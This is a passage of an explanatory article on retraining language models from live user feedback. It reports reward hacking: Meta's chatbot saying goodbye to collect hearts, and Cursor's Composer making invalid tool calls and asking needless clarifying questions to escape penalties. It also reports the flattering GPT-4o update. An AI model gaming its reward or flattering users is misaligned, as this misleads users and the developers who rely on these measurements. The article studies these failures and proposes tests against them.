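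Most companies update such models much less often. GitHub launched a similar feature for its Copilot assistant in February 2025 and reported several major model updates over the following months. Smaller teams can try the fast cycle with open-source software. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the model trains on users' accept and reject decisions, and the team releases it if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate. The test uses the same signal as the reward, so a model that had learned to raise acceptance in an unhelpful way would still pass.

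### Meta's heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of responses get one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because it was associated with users coming back. New users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of responses had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-ups.

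The team trained a reward model on a million logged responses to predict the chance of a heart. They then used it, along with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The policy wrote four answers at a time and learned from the best. One such run took one to two days on 256 H100 GPUs, much slower than Cursor's process. The policy trained on fresh answers, but a frozen reward model scored them instead of users.

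| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million responses. For the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 19%.

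The last column shows how the model exploited the reward. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to get one. The aggressive version started saying goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation, and in one conversation it did so repeatedly in reply to gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, which the team relied on the safety reward to offset.

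The reward model worked better as a test. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average reward score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users, so Meta could predict before release whether users would react better to a new version. But none of those versions had been trained directly on the score, and the prediction may be less reliable for a model that has been.

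### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer makes tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if success scored 1 and failure −1, a genuine attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success would average −0.6, while a discarded example would count as 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as failures.

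In the second, less obvious problem, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for bad code if it asked a question instead of editing. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage them when the request was clear. Composer asked more and more of them, and its rate of editing fell. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward. The company says the rate would otherwise have dropped steeply.

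In both cases, the model got a neutral score for doing less and a bad score for trying and failing. The simplified Tab reward has the same structure, but Tab users often want no suggestion. An agent asked to do a job needs to be penalized for inaction.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live updating makes such exploits more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't getting done. This safeguard fails when users enjoy the behaviour the model has learned, as happened at OpenAI.

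### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty or their own interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so the update cycle was not fast.

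OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined user ratings with other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift larger. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can rate advice within seconds but may not learn for weeks whether it was good.

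Automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm their doubts. It launched the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Like the ratings, the A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, so both could miss sycophancy.

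The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good.

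At one release every five hours, about 15 more versions could have come out between that Thursday and Sunday night. Each would have been trained on users' reactions to an increasingly flattering model, and if users kept rewarding flattery, each would have been worse than the last.

### Safety testing, privacy and consent

The experts who sensed a problem with GPT-4o had spent time talking to it, which they can't do for four releases a day. A company with a fast cycle could have people examine one version a week and use automatic tests to compare every later release with that version. Comparing each release only with the one before would miss a slow decline. A five-hour cycle can produce 33 releases a week, and if each scores 0.3 points lower on a safety test than the one before, a drop too small to notice, the model loses about 10 points in a week.

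Harms that develop slowly are also hard to trace. If users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot over a month, they will have talked to more than 100 versions of it, none of which was in use long enough to study. The company at least needs a record of which version wrote each answer.

Live feedback also lets malicious users influence the model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, warn that people could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated interactions, and that their training method can't distinguish helpful from hostile feedback. Meta's results suggest that a model can become less safe without any attack, because ordinary users rarely reward a refusal.

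The privacy risk depends partly on what the model learns to write. Tab learns from its own suggestions and a reward for each, although those suggestions can contain text copied from the user's files. The risk is greater if the model is trained to reproduce the user's own writing. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at the Chinese company Tencent on the code that programmers ended up with. Their pipeline filters out passwords, personal information and malicious code, and they say that such training also requires rigorous anonymisation. People cannot review billions of tokens in a five-hour training cycle, so filtering and anonymisation have to be automatic.

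Users can't easily withdraw consent after a model has been trained on their data. A company can delete a user's logs, but the current weights and every later version still reflect them. Removing their influence would require reverting to an earlier version or retraining without the data. The practical solution is to check for permission before an interaction enters the training data. For a coding tool, the person who clicks "agree" may not own the code, so permission may have to come from an employer.

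### Cheaper ways to use the same logs

Changing the prompt is the fastest option, as OpenAI's Sunday-night fix showed. Developers can also use retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. This suits facts that change, such as the details of a software library, and deleting a document removes it from all future answers. Neither method changes the weights, so neither causes the model to forget anything. But a longer prompt makes every request slower and more expensive, and instructions can't supply an ability the model lacks.

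If the weights have to change, training an adapter takes less memory than training the full model, though it doesn't make the feedback any more reliable. The most common kind freezes the original model and trains two thin matrices alongside each large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter 16 columns wide has 131,072 numbers to train, 0.8% of the original 16.8 million. If the adapters for a 13-billion-parameter model add 1% to its size, training needs about 28 GB for weights, gradients and optimiser state, against 208 GB for the full model. Switching off the adapter gives the reference model for DPO without a second copy, and restores the old behaviour if an update goes wrong.

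A company can also run DPO every few weeks on logged complaints. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit ratings. In the chat logs they used, about 12% of conversations showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction. Their method uses the answer that drew the complaint as the rejected answer. It then prompts the current model with the complaint and an instruction to improve, and uses the new answer as the chosen one.

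After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. With a correction for answer length, it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. In a version where the model wrote both answers, the uncorrected rate fell to 35.8%, which suggests that real failures make useful negative examples. But no judge checks that the new answer is better than the old one, and the method could teach the model to satisfy unreasonable complaints.

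Echo, the Tencent system, is simpler still because it uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to write the code that eventually filled the gap where it made its suggestion, as recorded in the logs. Dong and colleagues used 50,000 examples, fewer than 2% of the requests the product receives in a day. Over five months of improvements to the pipeline, the acceptance rate among Tencent Cloud's developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, it was 25.0% for the earlier model and 37.6% for the new one.

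Acceptance can rise because a model makes fewer suggestions, as Tab's did. Echo also trains on examples where the right output is no suggestion. A useful check is the share of users' code that the model wrote, which rose less than acceptance did, from 35.2% to 38.3%. These gains still show that a company can learn a lot from its users without releasing a new model every few hours. There is no direct comparison of Echo's method with Cursor's on the same product.

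### Learning from what users reply

A user's reply often contains more information than a rating. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model classify users' messages in a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again with some correction or clarification. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

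Kleine Buening and colleagues use such replies without turning them into ratings or pairs. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to "Is water wet?", the model writes a full sentence, and the user complains that they wanted only one word. The same model reads the original answer again, this time with the complaint included in the prompt. The advantage of each token is the change in its log-probability:

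A(t) = log π(token t | prompt, user's reply) − log π(token t | prompt)

Both terms also condition on the tokens before t. If the probability of continuing after "YES" falls from 0.4 to 0.1 when the complaint is added to the context, the advantage is −1.39. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its advantage is 0.18. Training then discourages the extra words and slightly encourages the correct answer. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

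The test used about 14,000 logged conversations that contained feedback, with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the data were off-policy. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures, by at most 2.6 points. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller, and its score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Imitating the logged answers was much worse, cutting the smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9.

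They also simulated individual users. A model trained on replies from someone who liked short, casual answers beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model adapted again. But the original model did about as well when its prompt included a full description of the user, so a saved profile takes less compute than training when a preference is stable and the user can state it. Training is more useful when people can't describe what they want, though one person's preferences shouldn't change a model that everyone shares. In a sample that Jin and colleagues studied, 60% of users preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers for beginners.

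### Does the model forget its other skills?

A model that trains repeatedly on one kind of work may get worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. On-policy training seems to reduce it. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) taught models a new task, such as the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, either with GRPO, an on-policy method, or by fine-tuning them on correct answers from a larger model. They then measured how much performance dropped on average across other tasks, including mathematics and safety.

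| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
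| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain the result. Fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting, but refreshing those answers before each pass through the data prevented most of it. A company that wants to protect old skills may therefore not need to retrain every few hours.

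*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.5, another correct answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.4. On-policy training mostly reinforces the first answer, because the model generates it most often. If training eliminates the wrong answers and keeps the two correct ones in proportion, the model is always right and its KL divergence from the original is 0.51. If a fine-tuning dataset contains only the second answer, the model has to move all its probability there to fit the data. It is also always right, but its divergence is 2.30.

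In their language-model experiments, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition task, fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that how far the model moves matters more than the algorithm. Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data are the main cause of the reduced forgetting, but the link with KL didn't always hold in their own experiments.

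These comparisons with fine-tuning each involve a single new task, so they don't show what happens after hundreds of live updates. On-policy training can also cause forgetting. Lanchantin and colleagues' model got worse at mathematics after online DPO on chat alone, but not when they mixed in mathematics prompts. In the closest test of repeated updating, Kleine Buening and colleagues' model learned three compatible preferences one after another over 1,500 simulated interactions and kept the earlier ones. Developers of a live system should include some prompts for older skills in every update and test those skills before each release.

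### What a fast cycle needs

The first requirement is enough traffic to tell whether a new version is better. If a share p of responses gets a certain reaction, and the company wants to detect a relative change of d, an A/B test needs roughly this many responses for each version:

16 · (1 − p) / (p · d²)

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

| How often the reaction occurs | To detect a 10% change | To detect a 2% change |
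|---|---|---|
| 25% of responses | 4,800 | 120,000 |
| 1% of responses | 158,000 | 4 million |
| 0.1% of responses, like Meta's hearts | 1.6 million | 40 million |

A coding tool that shows 100,000 suggestions a day, with a quarter accepted, would need over two days to detect a 2% change in the acceptance rate. If it released a new version every five hours, it couldn't evaluate each one before releasing the next. Detecting the change would actually take longer than two days, because many suggestions go to the same people and so aren't independent.

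Users must also react quickly. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit, but as agents take on longer jobs, they may hear from the user only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be clearer, because the user is judging finished work, but there will be less of it. It is also harder to tell which step helped or hurt the result. Cursor faced a similar problem in training Composer 2.5, where one wrong tool call among hundreds would have had almost no effect on the final reward. It inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model towards the probabilities it produced with the hint.

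Quick feedback is useful only if it reflects what the user needs. Keeping code in a project is better evidence that a suggestion was good than accepting it, because programmers accept suggestions and then delete them. For advice on health or relationships, users' reactions within five hours don't reliably show whether the advice was good, so retraining on a fast cycle is a poor choice for those conversations.

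Finally, the automatic tests have to measure things that the reward leaves out. Some of these are simple rates, such as how often the model edits files, makes an invalid tool call, refuses a request or says goodbye. Sudden changes in these rates would have revealed the problems at Cursor and Meta. Sycophancy needs its own test, such as a set of prompts in which the user is confidently wrong. If any test fails after a release, the system should restore the last good version and stop training until someone has found the cause, because the newest logs contain reactions to the faulty model.
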